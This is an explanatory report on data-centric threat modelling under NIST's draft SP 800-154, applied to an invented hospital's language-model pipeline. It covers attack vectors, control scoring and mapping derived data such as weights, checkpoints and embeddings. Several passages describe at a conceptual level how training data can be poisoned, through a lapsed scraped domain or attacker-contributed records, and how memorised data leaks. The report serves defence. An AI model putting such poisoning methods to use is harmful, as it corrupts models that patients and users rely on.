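# Data-centric threat modelling for AI systems: NIST SP 800-154 and the process-based alternatives

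## What threat modelling is and how a machine learning pipeline uses data

Threat modelling is a structured way of working out how an attacker could harm something and which defences protect it. Data-centric threat modelling begins with a chosen body of data, such as a hospital's patient records or the examples from which a company trains a model, and looks at every place that holds the data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes widely used computer security guides, set out the method in draft Special Publication 800-154. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), as the draft is titled, describes it as a form of risk assessment that models both attack and defence "for selected data within a system".

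The method is meant to help an organisation with limited resources choose the controls that best protect particular data. General lists of good practice (encrypt the disks, install updates, train the staff) give little help in deciding which controls to adopt first, because they are not written with particular data in mind. Souppaya and Scarfone offered their draft so that organisations need not rely "solely on conventional 'best practice' recommendations". Their procedure has four steps: describing the data and the system, identifying attacks, assessing controls, and analysing the whole.

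NIST (2016) announced the initial public draft of SP 800-154 on 14 March 2016 and took comments until 15 April. Murugiah Souppaya of NIST and Karen Scarfone of Scarfone Cybersecurity wrote it. Nothing further happened until 23 January 2025, when NIST added a note that it plans to finalise the publication. At the end of May 2026, the publication's page still showed only the 2016 draft. NIST's *News & Updates* for 25 June to 22 October 2026 lists other guides, including a July draft on the security of AI data centres, but no final SP 800-154. News coverage up to December 2026 does not report one either, though this is weaker evidence because the press can easily miss a NIST guide. Anyone who cites SP 800-154 is therefore citing a 2016 proposal for ordinary computer systems.

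### The vocabulary of attack and defence

A threat is any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system. Theft, a clerk's carelessness and a flooded server room are all threats. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A control is a measure that reduces a risk. NIST traditionally sorts controls into technical (encryption), operational (a routine for checking new files before anyone uses them) and management (a rule about who may approve a new dataset).

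What counts as harm depends on which of three security objectives somebody has for the data. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means that nobody changes or destroys it improperly. Availability means that the people who need it can get it in time. Meeting one objective can make another harder to meet. For example, keeping an extra copy of a training set in a second building improves availability but gives a thief another place to steal it from. The importance of each objective also depends on the data. Confidentiality hardly matters for a public collection of street photographs used to train a company's model, but integrity may matter a great deal.

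The draft's most distinctive definition is of a vulnerability, which Souppaya and Scarfone define as a trust assumption about people, processes or technology that someone can violate to exploit a system. NIST's glossary, which collects definitions from its publications, includes the more usual kind, in which a vulnerability is a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation.

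The difference is clear in machine learning. Suppose a company trains a language model on web pages that a program collects automatically (this is called scraping), using a list of web addresses that somebody checked a year ago. Since then, the owner of one site has let its registration lapse, and a stranger has bought the name and filled the site with false statements about a medicine. The scraper and the training software both work correctly, and the model learns the false statements. An engineer looking for a weakness in the code would find nothing to repair. The company wrongly trusted that the pages were honest, or at least that they were still the pages somebody had checked. Changing or adding training data so that the trained model misbehaves is called data poisoning.

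This definition of a vulnerability is so wide that the search for them has no natural end. Every computer system rests on more trust assumptions than anyone could list (that the processor adds correctly, that the night guard is who he claims to be). The search becomes manageable only once the analyst has said which data matters and which objective matters most for it. That is a fair argument for starting with the data, and it probably applies more strongly to a system that takes in millions of pages of text from strangers.

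An attack vector is one segment of the path that an attack takes. In the draft, it has three parts: a source, malicious content, and a component that processes the content. In the scraping case, the source is the website under its new owner, the content is the false text, and the processor is the software that collects and trains on it. A person can also be the processor. A thief who wants a set of medical letters might first send an engineer a forged e-mail asking for a password, and then type the password into the storage service. That attack has two vectors. The engineer processes the malicious content in the first, and the storage service does in the second. Splitting the path this way is useful because blocking either segment stops the whole attack, and one may be much cheaper to block.

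### From collection to retraining

A machine learning pipeline is the series of stages that turns raw data into a working model and puts the model into use. In an invented example, a hospital wants an assistant that drafts the letters its doctors write when a patient goes home. The hospital starts with a language model that a supplier has trained on web pages, and trains it further on the hospital's own old letters. The table lists the data that enters and leaves each stage.

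| Stage | Data that enters | Data that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Old letters in the hospital's record system | A raw copy of the letters, with a note of where they came from |
| Cleaning and labelling | The raw copy | A training set with labels, a separate test set, a pile of rejected letters |
| Training | The training set, the supplier's model | A new model, saved intermediate versions, training logs |
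| Evaluation | The new model, the test set | Scores, sample drafts, reviewers' comments |
| Deployment | The approved model, doctors' requests, passages from patients' notes | Draft letters, logs of requests and drafts |
| Monitoring | The logs, doctors' corrections | Error reports, a set of flagged drafts |
| Retraining | Corrected letters, flagged drafts, new records | The next training set and, from it, the next model |

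Collection moves data out of the system that held it. In the invented hospital, the letters go from a record system whose access rules developed over years to a project folder created last week. Collection is also the time to record provenance, meaning where the data came from and what people did to it afterwards, because reconstructing it later is laborious and sometimes impossible.

Cleaning means removing duplicates and broken files, and often stripping out names and addresses. Labelling means attaching the answer that the model should learn to give. For a program that reads X-rays, a label might be "fracture" or "no fracture". For a language model it might be a well-written letter, or a person's judgement about which of two drafts is better. Labellers have to see the data, and they often work for an outside company. The team also sets some examples aside as a test set, which it must not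 use for training.

Training produces the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them, in a large language model) that determine what output the model gives for any input. Training software feeds in the examples in batches, measures how far the model's output is from the wanted one, and shifts every weight slightly to shrink the error. In its simplest form one step is

w′ = w − ηg

where w stands for the current weights and w′ for the new ones, g is the gradient (the direction in which the error on this batch grows fastest) and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Real training uses more elaborate versions of the rule, but in all of them the batch enters through g, so each example leaves some trace in the weights. For a single ordinary letter the trace is usually faint. A passage that is very unusual, or that occurs many times, can leave enough of one for a user to get it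 back out nearly word for word. Weights are thus derived data: something computed from the original data that can reveal it or carry its faults.

During a long training run, the software also at intervals saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash means losing hours of work rather than weeks. Each checkpoint is a usable model containing the same kind of traces, and old ones are easy to forget about.

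Evaluation matters for security because its result decides whether the model goes into use. If letters from the training set are also in the test set, the score will be too high. Somebody who can alter the test set can also get a bad model approved.

At deployment, the weights go onto the servers that answer requests. Many systems also use a retrieval index, a searchable store of documents from which the model receives passages at the time of use. Most of these indexes depend on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text (or an image) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To build an index for the invented hospital, an engineer would cut patients' notes into short passages, compute an embedding for each and store the two together. When a doctor asks for a letter, the software computes an embedding of the request, finds the passages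 with the closest embeddings and adds them to the text that the model reads. People can't read an embedding, but it is not encryption, because it has to preserve much of the text's meaning to work. Someone who steals an embedding can sometimes recover part of the text.

Data is easier to remove from the index than from the weights. If an engineer in the invented hospital deletes a note and its embedding from the index, the model no longer receives that note, starting with the next request. Deleting a letter from the training set does not change the existing weights or any of the checkpoints. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the letter, which is expensive.

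Monitoring collects requests, drafts, complaints and doctors' corrections while the assistant is in use. These logs may contain as much about patients as the original records did. Retraining feeds some of this material back to the start of the pipeline, which makes the pipeline a loop. One model's output can end up in the next model's training set, and a person who can only send requests to the assistant may, through the logs, slightly influence what the next model learns. Teams that drew their pipeline as a straight line can miss these routes into the training data.

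### Kinds of threat modelling, and what "process-based" means

Souppaya and Scarfone sort the kinds of threat modelling by what the analyst models, the phase of the lifecycle and the goal. The analyst might model a piece of data, an application, a single machine or a whole system. Some methods suit software that is still being designed, and others suit systems in daily use. Designers of new software aim to ship fewer vulnerabilities, people who run an existing system aim to improve its overall security, and an analyst who works data-centrically aims to protect particular data, perhaps with less protection for everything else. Machine learning doesn't fit neatly into one lifecycle phase, because a model that the example hospital retrains every month is in daily use and under development at the same time.

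This report calls a threat modelling method "process-based" if it starts from what the system does, or from an attacker's course of action, rather than from chosen data. The term covers STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, and PASTA, a seven-stage procedure that simulates attacks. It has no fixed usage elsewhere. Some people would take it to mean any method with a documented procedure, which would include SP 800-154, and others would think of business processes. Practitioners more often speak of methods centred on assets, attackers or software.

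Both starting points appear even among people who otherwise agree. In 2020 fifteen security professionals wrote the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, which, as Infosecurity Magazine's *#RSAC* reports, defines threat modelling as an analysis of a system that highlights concerns about security and privacy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, an opinion piece, gives the four questions associated with the manifesto: what a team is building, how that could fail or be attacked, how to respond, and whether the team's work was good enough. Teams usually answer the first question by drawing the system. Yet Alyssa Miller, one of the fifteen, told a conference in 2022 that threat modelling comes down to two questions, first which assets are important and then what could go wrong with them.

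The opinion piece also argues that AI makes all four of the manifesto's questions harder to answer, partly because a generative model's outcomes vary from one trial to the next, so a defender can offer only statistical assurances. This seems right about the model itself but less obviously right about the rest of the pipeline, since the project folder, labelling tool and checkpoint store are conventional software that an analyst can examine by conventional means.

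In practice, analysts mix the two approaches. NIST's draft guide *Genomic Data Threat Modeling* (2025) covers one kind of data, but its analysts used STRIDE to find threats to the system's components and to the data flows between them. They then mapped the threats to existing cybersecurity and privacy taxonomies and listed possible mitigations.

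## The four steps of NIST SP 800-154 and its worked example

Souppaya and Scarfone ordered their four steps so that each one reduces what the next has to cover. They illustrate the steps with a laptop that holds a spreadsheet of workers' compensation data, which records employees' injuries at work and the payments they claimed. The example involves no machine learning, and it is small enough for a reader to follow one control through to its score.

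| Step | What the analyst does | Result for the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Characterise the system and data | Chooses the data, finds where it may be, sets the security objectives, lists who has access | One spreadsheet, six authorised locations, confidentiality as the only objective |
| 2. Select attack vectors | Lists ways to attack the data at each location and keeps the ones that matter most | Five vectors: 1c, 1d, 2b, 2c and 4a |
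| 3. Characterise controls | Lists possible changes to the controls and estimates their effects and drawbacks | Four controls |
| 4. Analyse the model | Compares the controls across the vectors | A score for each control on each vector it hinders |

### Step 1: the system and its data

The analyst should first limit the system to one machine, or a few closely related ones, that hold the chosen data. A company with customer records on two hundred servers would therefore build several small models, or model only the servers that concern it most. Under the draft, the analyst then records at least four things about the system.

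The first is the data's authorised locations, the places where it is meant to be. They come in five kinds:

- storage, such as a file on a disk
- transmission, such as the same file crossing a wireless network
- the execution environment, chiefly the memory that a program uses while the file is open
- input, such as figures that somebody types on a keyboard
- output, such as a screen or a printed page

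The laptop example has six locations but there are only five kinds of location, so at least one kind occurs twice. Security professionals tend to think of storage and transmission, because encryption covers both. In the other three kinds, the data usually has to be readable. For example, a spreadsheet program has to decrypt a column before it can add it up or show it to a clerk.

The second item is how the data moves between these locations. For example, a new spreadsheet may exist only in memory until its user saves it, which puts a copy on the disk. In a complicated system, working out these movements can mean interviewing users and tracing the system's functions first, and this probably takes most of the labour in step 1.

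Third, the analyst selects the security objectives, which may be all three or only one. The laptop model covers only confidentiality, which makes the rest of the analysis smaller. An attack that silently changes a payment from $900 to $9,000 would matter a good deal to the injured employee, but it falls outside this model because it reveals no information.

The last item is the people and processes whose access could affect the chosen objectives. For a confidentiality model, this means everyone and everything that can read the data: the user, the administrators, the spreadsheet program, and any background service that opens files. Someone who can delete the spreadsheet but not read it would be included only if the model also covered availability.

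### Step 2: the attack vectors

For each location, the analyst next identifies the attack vectors somebody could use to defeat the objective there. Each vector has a source, malicious content and a processor.

Souppaya and Scarfone use a malicious e-mail attachment to show how many vectors one familiar attack can contain. They count five between the attacker and the harm. In one, the mail server is the source, the attachment is the content, and the employee's mail program is the processor. In a later one, the mail program is the source, and the application that opens the attachment is the processor. The attachment remains the content throughout, while the source and processor change.

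Each of the five vectors is a chance to stop the attack. A filter at the mail server can remove the attachment, but it protects only against files that come by e-mail. An up-to-date application can open the file without harm, even if it comes on a memory stick. An analyst who wrote down "malicious attachment" as a single threat could not see this difference.

A full list of vectors for six locations would be long and mostly far-fetched. At the end of Step 2, the analyst therefore estimates how likely each vector is and how much harm it would do, and drops those that don't justify further work. Five vectors remain for the laptop, two for the first location, two for the second and one for the fourth. In labels such as 1c and 1d, the number stands for the location and the letter for one way of attacking it.

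Selecting the attack vectors affects the result more than the step's small place in the procedure suggests, because the later steps don't count a control's effect on discarded vectors. If an analyst discards laptop theft as too unlikely, for example, disk encryption loses most of its value in the model, however cheap it is. The draft leaves these likelihood estimates to the analyst's judgement, so recording why each vector was discarded is worth the few minutes it takes.

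### Step 3: the controls

The analyst next lists control changes that might hinder the selected vectors. A change can be a new control or a different setting for an existing one. The analyst does not need to list everything the organisation already does, because the next decision is about what to change. The laptop example has four entries, including multifactor authentication and a bundle of measures built around antivirus software. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone.

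Each control then needs two sorts of estimate. The first is its effectiveness, which the analyst judges separately for each attack vector because a control that works well against one attack may be useless against another. For example, multifactor authentication is a strong defence against a stranger who has learned the user's password, but it does very little against malware that starts running after the user has logged in.

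The other estimate covers the control's drawbacks, which are what it costs to buy and run and how much it reduces the system's functionality, usability and performance. These drawbacks are the same whichever attack the control is meant to stop. Employees who need their phones to log in, for example, have to find them every time. Ratings of low, medium or high are enough for both estimates. Greater precision would usually be false, because few organisations have measured how often a given control stops a given attack.

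### Step 4: the scores

In the last step the analyst looks at all of this together and decides which controls would reduce the risk best. The draft suggests ways of doing so and does not prescribe one. For the laptop, Souppaya and Scarfone turn the ratings into points and multiply:

score of a control on a vector = (points for the control's drawbacks) × (points for its effectiveness on that vector)

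A control earns more drawback points the milder its drawbacks are, so a high score is always good. Multifactor authentication has 12 drawback points. Its effectiveness on vectors 1c and 2b is 3, and its score on each of them is therefore

12 × 3 = 36

The multiplication gives effectiveness a lot of weight. If the analyst had rated multifactor authentication one point less effective on vector 1c, its score there would have fallen from 36 to 24 (12 × 2). One point less for its drawbacks would have lowered the score only to 33 (11 × 3). This imbalance seems sensible for a method whose purpose is protection, but it comes from the form of the calculation, and an organisation on a tight budget might want a different weighting.

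With four controls and five vectors there are up to twenty scores, and the draft has no rule for turning them into a decision. The obvious way is to add up each control's scores over all the vectors:

- multifactor authentication: 36 + 36 = 72
- the antivirus bundle: 100

The draft doesn't give either total, but by this measure the bundle is the better choice. However, a control can get a high total by hindering many vectors only moderately. If the bundle's 100 points are spread over three or more vectors, it averages at most about 33 per affected vector, below multifactor authentication's 36. An organisation worried mainly about stolen passwords could reasonably choose multifactor authentication despite its lower total.

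Sums also depend on how finely the analyst divided the attacks in step 2. An analyst could split vector 1c, for example, into one vector for a stolen password typed at the laptop's keyboard and another for the same password used over the network. If multifactor authentication scored 36 on both, its total would rise from 72 to 108, though the spreadsheet would be no safer. Totals are comparable only within one model, and only if its vectors are roughly similar in breadth.

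The formula also omits likelihood and impact. They help the analyst decide which vectors to keep in step 2, but after that every remaining vector counts equally. If 1c were ten times as likely as 2b, multifactor authentication would still score 36 on each. This is the most serious gap in the example, because the analyst has already made the estimates and then discards them. Multiplying each score by a weight for its vector would restore them. An analyst has to test case by case whether such repairs change the order of the controls.

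The scores also don't show how effective two controls are together. Both might stop the same attacks, so that the second adds little, or each might stop attacks the other misses. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Security Control Selection* (Léveillé and Jaskolka, 2024) calculates combined effectiveness as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the two controls' effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. Controls of 0.6 and 0.5 therefore have a combined effectiveness of 0.8. The formula fits controls that fail independently, but it overstates the combined effectiveness of controls that share a weakness.

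The example is best read as showing that an organisation can compare different kinds of controls on one scale. It doesn't establish, and the draft doesn't claim, that antivirus software protects a spreadsheet better than multifactor authentication does.

### What the method covers

SP 800-154 treats availability as a property of data. If an attacker deletes the only copy of the spreadsheet, or encrypts it and demands a ransom, the data is unavailable and the attack is in scope. An attack that only disables a system is out of scope. In the invented hospital from the previous section, destroying the collected letters is therefore in scope, but flooding the drafting assistant with requests until it stops answering is not, provided the letters and the patients' notes can still be reached another way.

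System availability and data availability can overlap. When the only server that holds a set of records goes down, the system and the data become unavailable together. An analyst can tell whether data availability is affected by asking whether the people who need the data can still get it in time. A hospital that relied heavily on its assistant would also want a separate plan for the out-of-scope case, since that failure can also keep doctors from sending patients home on time.

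The draft counts privacy as part of confidentiality, which keeps the number of objectives at three. This works well for theft and leaks, where somebody reads data without permission, but less well for misuse by people who have permission. Suppose the invented hospital's patients agreed that staff could use their letters for treatment, and the hospital then trained a model on those letters. Everyone who handled them might have had a valid account and a reason to open them. Confidentiality in the ordinary sense would be intact, but many patients would say that the hospital had violated their privacy. An analyst who follows the draft has to remember to include such limits on use in step 1, as part of what each person and process may do with the data.

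### Why not a list of best practices?

NIST (2016) offered the method as a supplement to general lists of good practice. For example, an organisation doesn't need a threat model to know that it should keep the software updated on any laptop that stores a spreadsheet.

Such lists are not written for particular data, so they can recommend a control that does nothing for the objective at hand. Nearly every list includes regular backups, for instance. In the laptop model, a backup would earn no points, because confidentiality is the only objective, and it would add another location for the analyst to examine. The backup may still be a good idea, but the model shows that its benefit is availability and that it adds some exposure.

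The four-step method also links every control to the vectors it hinders, every vector to a location, and every location to the chosen data. A manager who doubts a recommendation can trace these links and dispute a particular estimate, such as the 3 given to multifactor authentication on vector 2b. This traceability is probably more useful than the scores, which rest on rough judgements. Whether the chosen data is the right starting point is a separate question that depends on what such a model can overlook.

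SP 800-154 is designed to be customised. It sets out principles that any sound data-centric method should include, and leaves the level of detail, the rating scales and the analysis in step 4 to its users. A small firm could use ratings of low, medium and high, while a bank might use monetary estimates instead. Scores therefore have no meaning outside the model that produced them, and the firm's cannot be compared with the bank's. A supplier's report that it "followed SP 800-154" is of little use to customers unless the supplier also shows them its data locations, the attack vectors it discarded and its reasons.

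## Choosing the data to protect and mapping where it is held

Step 1 takes little work in NIST's laptop example, because the data in a spreadsheet stays the same when somebody saves, opens or prints it. A machine learning pipeline converts its data into lists of numbers, model weights and new text, so the analyst has to decide which forms count as the data of interest before looking for it.

The hospital in this invented example downloads an open-weight language model, one whose supplier publishes the weights for anyone to run. It then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on 40,000 of its doctors' old discharge letters. When a doctor asks for a new letter, the assistant looks up the patient's earlier letters in a retrieval index that engineers built from the same 40,000 letters. The hospital runs everything on its own machines.

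### Choosing the data and the objective

The letters, the fine-tuned weights, the test set and the password to the project folder all look worth protecting in this pipeline. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, the Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) separate assets that have value of their own from assets that matter because they protect other assets or lead to them. For example, a thief who wants encrypted personal data also needs the key, but the key has no other use to him.

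By that test, the letters are the hospital's data of interest, and the password is only a way to reach them. The weights are less obvious, since training costs money. But anyone can download the supplier's original, and the hospital would guard its own version mainly because it may contain patients' details. The weights therefore go on the map as a place where someone might find the letters. A company that sells access to its own model could reasonably make the weights its data of interest instead.

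A workable definition of the data describes its content rather than the file or folder that holds it. Here it is the text of the 40,000 letters, together with anything from which someone could recover a statement about an identifiable patient. "The file of cleaned letters in the project folder" would be too narrow, because deleting that file would seem to remove the data while copies remained elsewhere. "All patient data" would be too broad, because it would include X-rays, bills and laboratory results, each with different users, and the analyst would end up modelling the whole hospital. Data with a different security objective probably needs its own model. If the assistant also consulted a public list of drug doses, for instance, only the list's integrity would matter.

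The hospital puts confidentiality first because nobody can take back a leaked diagnosis, whereas a doctor reads every draft before signing it and can catch some of the errors. If the assistant sent its letters out unread, a wrong dose could reach a patient, and there would be a good case for putting integrity first. Availability comes last because the record system keeps the original letters. The analyst should write down that integrity and availability are postponed, since readers of the threat model can't otherwise tell whether the hospital considered them.

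### When an unaltered record misleads a model

A checksum is a short number that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file does. It is a good test of integrity for most data, but training data can pass it and still cause a model to make errors, because the model learns from the collection as a whole.

If the script that exports the invented hospital's letters takes them only from the surgical wards, every letter is genuine and complete, but the assistant learns to give surgical advice to patients with heart failure. Old letters can also mislead the assistant, even if nobody has altered them, because a letter from ten years ago may recommend a dose that was correct then but is wrong now. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes this kind of problem in *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (December 2020) as a "change of concept", which occurs when the meaning of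 an input or a label changes, for example because of new regulations.

An attacker can also add new records without changing existing ones. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe a dataset assembled from two sources, one trusted and one controlled by an attacker. The attacker can still poison the training, even though he can't read the trusted half and his records have to look innocent enough to pass a manual check during labelling. The Intel researchers call the ability to add records "contribute" and regard it as unusually common and damaging in AI.

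An integrity objective for training data therefore has to include statements about the collection as a whole. The hospital's might state that every letter came from a doctor's account in the record system, that each department supplied roughly its usual share, and that no letter follows withdrawn drug guidance. A checksum can't confirm any of these. Someone has to compare the collection with the hospital's records, and a pharmacist has to check for withdrawn guidance.

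### Eight kinds of asset and nine kinds of power over them

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues built "contribute" into a larger scheme, which they designed for threat models that start from assets rather than particular attacks. The scheme has eight asset types, which the right-hand column of the table applies to the invented hospital.

| Asset type | What it includes | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
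| Inputs | Requests, earlier conversation, retrieved passages, results from other software | A doctor's request, with passages from the patient's earlier letters |
| Outputs | Generated text, error messages, actions that the model requests | A draft letter |
| Output details or explanations | Confidence scores, reasons for an output | A list of the earlier letters behind a draft |
| Dataset | Raw data, encoded data such as embeddings, labels, notes on origin | The 40,000 letters and the retrieval index |
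| Model parameters | Weights, updates during training, intermediate values while the model runs | The fine-tuned weights and the checkpoints |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | Rules and thresholds for judging data or a model | The score a new model must reach |
| Validation or monitoring results | Accuracy figures, analyses of errors, signs of change over time | Reviewers' comments, error reports |
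| Hyperparameters | Settings for the model's design, the data processing and the training | The size of each training step |

Validation results are easy to overlook. They show where a model fails, which helps anyone planning an attack. In the hospital, they can also contain letters, because a reviewer who reports a bad draft will probably paste it into the report.

The scheme then divides the three security objectives into nine capabilities that an attacker might gain. Four of them refine confidentiality:

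- inspect: read the whole asset
- partially inspect: read some of it
- indirectly inspect: infer something about it from its use or its effects
- monitor: see whether anything uses it, and how often

Another four refine integrity:

- make arbitrary changes: alter any part of it
- make limited changes: alter only a part, or only in ways that nobody will notice
- influence: affect it by way of something related to it
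- contribute: add to it without being able to read it

The ninth is to withhold the asset, which is the ordinary loss of availability.

These finer divisions matter most when someone has only limited access. Somebody who sees only that the hospital's search service fetched one patient's letters this morning has not read the letters, but has probably learned that the patient is back in hospital. A conventional analysis might record no loss of confidentiality, whereas the Intel scheme classes this as "monitor".

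In the scheme, strong capabilities imply weaker ones, so someone who can make arbitrary changes to an asset can also inspect it, contribute to it and delete it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues chose these implications to be cautious, so an analyst starts with the full set and removes any that don't apply. For example, if an upload tool lets a clerk overwrite letters but not open them, the analyst can remove "inspect".

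The scheme's most useful rule for mapping is that power over one asset gives an attacker power, usually weaker, over the assets that depend on it. For example, an attacker who can make arbitrary changes to a training set can influence the model, and one who can rewrite a request can influence the answer. Power over one component likewise gives weaker power over the whole, which is why control of one source became "contribute" for the two-source dataset.

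"Weaker" here describes how much control an attacker has, which is a poor guide to how much harm he can do. A person who adds fifty false letters to the hospital's set can't choose any of the model's weights, but the one wrong dose the model learns from them may be all he wanted. The rule is also reasoned from typical cases, as the researchers acknowledge with the word "typically", so an analyst has to check it against the system at hand.

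ENISA's older list is wider but less analytical. It has six categories: data, models, actors, processes, environment and tools, and artefacts. The data category has ten entries, from raw data to the testing set, and ENISA assigns each asset to the lifecycle stages where it occurs. The list is a better checklist for people and equipment, such as data brokers, cloud providers and monitoring tools, but it has no ladder of capabilities and no rule for tracing harm from one entry to another. Its ten kinds of data also come almost entirely from building and testing a model, and none covers the requests and drafts that build up once people use it, which in the hospital are full of patients' details.

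### Derived data

The largest difference between an AI pipeline and NIST's laptop example is derived data. An analyst can find nearly every copy on the laptop by looking for spreadsheets, but most of the data they need to find in a pipeline no longer looks like the original.

Weights, checkpoints, embeddings, logs, features and caches are all derived data. Features are values that a program computes from a record for a model to use, such as a patient's age and number of medicines. A few features together can identify someone even after the name has been removed. Caches hold recent results so that software needn't compute them again. Training software often caches a version of the text in which a number stands for each word or part of a word. Anyone with the model's published vocabulary can turn these numbers back into the exact original text, even though the file looks meaningless.

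This last case is an exception to the rule that an attacker's power weakens as it spreads. The rule fits computation that mixes many records together, as training does. When a program only copies or re-encodes a letter, an attacker who can read the output can also read the letter.

An attacker who tampers with the letters affects the model that engineers later train on them. Reading spreads in the opposite direction, because an attacker who has the model can learn about the letters used to train it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that a model partly memorises its training set, so people can indirectly inspect the set by studying the model's behaviour, even though the set is not installed on the servers that answer requests. Their summary of the pipeline's stages marks the dataset as "not present" at deployment, which is true of the files but, as their discussion of memorisation makes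 clear, not of the contents.

The map must therefore cover computation as well as storage. For each program that reads the protected data, the analyst can list everything it writes, including temporary files, add to the map any result that could reveal a letter, and then do the same for the programs that read those results. The analyst stops following a branch when its results no longer reveal anything. An overall accuracy score for the hospital's test set would end a branch, since nobody could learn about a patient from it. Under an integrity objective, the same score would stay on the map, because a corrupted test set makes it wrong. The choice of objective thus affects how far the map extends as well as how controls are later ranked.

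Some data exists only while a program runs. During training, software may make altered copies of the examples, for instance by replacing a word with a synonym, to give the model more variety. It normally discards these copies after use. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that nobody usually reviews them and that training needs only permission to read the original dataset. The hospital could record on its map that letters appear in altered form in the execution environment and that the training program has no right to change the export.

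### Records that help with the map

An analyst can usually start from an existing record, and the best one is the data's provenance, if somebody kept it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its American, Australian and New Zealand counterparts published *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide to securing the data that trains and runs AI systems. According to Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre* (2025), a summary of the guide's ten recommended actions, the guide advises organisations to use authoritative sources where they can and to keep a secure provenance database with cryptographic signatures. A signature lets a reader detect later changes to an entry, but it doesn't show that the entry was correct when it was signed.

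Dataset documentation gives context that such a database may lack: why the dataset's creators collected the data, what they removed, which groups are missing and which uses the people in it agreed to. An AI bill of materials lists the parts of a system, such as its models, datasets and software libraries, with their versions and suppliers. Both help trace what went into a model but are less useful for tracing what came out of it, because people generally write them before the system has produced any logs, and few would think to list old checkpoints.

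Data classification, which means finding data and labelling it by sensitivity, can help to locate unrecorded copies. In the NIST draft *Data Classification Practices*, Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2026) demonstrated it on unstructured data, which is data not organised into database columns, such as letters and e-mails. They used commercial tools to discover, identify and label the contents of an artificial collection. The draft lists training AI models among the uses that labelling prepares data for. A classification tool could well find a forgotten copy of the hospital's letters on a shared drive. It would be unlikely to find them in a file of weights or embeddings, where there is no text to match.

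People are also a source of information about where data is held, and security staff may not be the right people to lead the mapping. The CISO Council's *Federal Zero Trust Data Security Guide* (2024) gives US agencies a five-stage plan that begins with finding, listing and labelling data and mapping its flows. Zero trust is an approach in which no request gains access merely by coming from inside the network. The guide suggests that the chief data officer or the data's stewards lead this first stage. Security specialists typically lead the risk analysis that follows. This division seems sensible for the hospital too, since the engineers who move the letters know about the temporary folder and the security team may not.

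None of these records will show much about a supplier whose pipeline is closed to view. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend that an analyst write down what an attacker could have done to the supplier's component before it arrived, in the same nine terms as for the organisation's own systems, together with a reason for each assumption. Provenance information, the supplier's reputation and the component's record in wide use can all justify a milder assumption. Entries for the invented hospital might read as follows:

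- The supplier's training data: assume that outsiders could contribute, because the supplier trained on web pages.
- The weights file in transit: assume that nobody could change it, because its checksum matched the one on the supplier's website.
- The supplier's own staff and checkpoints: no information, so assume that an insider could make limited changes.

A company's reputation usually gets more credit than it deserves. A large company may guard its servers very well, which makes it less likely that an intruder altered the model's weights, but this gives little reason to think that training data taken from millions of strangers' web pages is trustworthy. Writing a separate entry for each asset helps keep analysts from trusting the pages just because they trust the servers.

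The entries also show that the hospital can leave the supplier's systems out of the confidentiality model for now, because it runs the AI model on its own machines and the supplier never receives a letter. If the hospital instead sent its requests to a model on the supplier's servers, the map would have to include those servers and their logs, and the contract's retention terms would be one of the map's sources.

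### The hospital's six locations

The invented hospital's map has six rows. Each can hold the letters in more than one of the NIST draft's five kinds of location.

| Location | Form in which the letters are there | Who and what may have access |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Export store | Full text: the raw copy, the training set, the test set and the rejected letters | Data engineers, labellers, storage administrators, the cleaning program |
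| 2. Training cluster and checkpoints | Full text in memory and caches; traces in saved versions of the model | Machine learning engineers, cluster administrators, the training program |
| 3. Fine-tuned weights | Traces, which may include whole passages | Machine learning engineers, server administrators, the program that runs the model; indirectly, every doctor who can send a request |
| 4. Retrieval index | Passages of text with their embeddings | Index administrators, the search service; doctors, for the current patient only |
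| 5. Prompts and outputs | Retrieved passages and new drafts, in memory, on the network and on screens | The doctor treating the patient, the assistant's software, network and server administrators |
| 6. Logs | Copies of prompts and drafts, error reports, doctors' corrections | Support staff, monitoring engineers, log administrators, the program that gathers letters for retraining |

Letters move from the export store to the cluster, which produces the weights. They also go from the export store to the index, and from there into a prompt each time a doctor asks for a draft. The prompt and the draft go into the logs, and some of the logs go back to the export store for retraining.

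The map deliberately omits the hospital's record system, where the letters originated. That system existed before the assistant, and the hospital has presumably protected it for years. Omitting it keeps the threat model manageable, but a thief could get the same letters there, so the analyst should state the omission. Even without the record system, the six rows only loosely follow the NIST draft's advice to limit a threat model to one machine or a few closely related ones. A hospital with more time might draw separate maps for building the assistant and running it.

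The access column is the hardest to fill in. Job titles are a start. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for building security into machine learning operations, describes eight roles, including data engineer, data scientist and software engineer. These roles cover the people who build and direct a system but leave out the hospital's labellers and doctors. ENISA's category of actors fills some of the gap because it includes end users and outside suppliers of data, models and computing. Job titles show only who ought to have access, so the permissions on each system are needed to find out who actually has it. Those permissions often include service accounts, which are logins used by programs rather than people.

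While checking permissions, the analyst will probably find copies of the letters outside the six authorised locations, such as on an engineer's laptop. Somebody should delete each of these copies, or a person with the authority to approve its location should do so and add the location to the table.

### Common mistakes and their signs

The most common mistake is probably to end the map at the training set. The team traces the letters carefully through export and cleaning, then assumes that the trained model retains none of their content. One sign of this mistake is that every row of the map names a folder or a database. Another is that nobody can say how many checkpoints exist or who deletes them.

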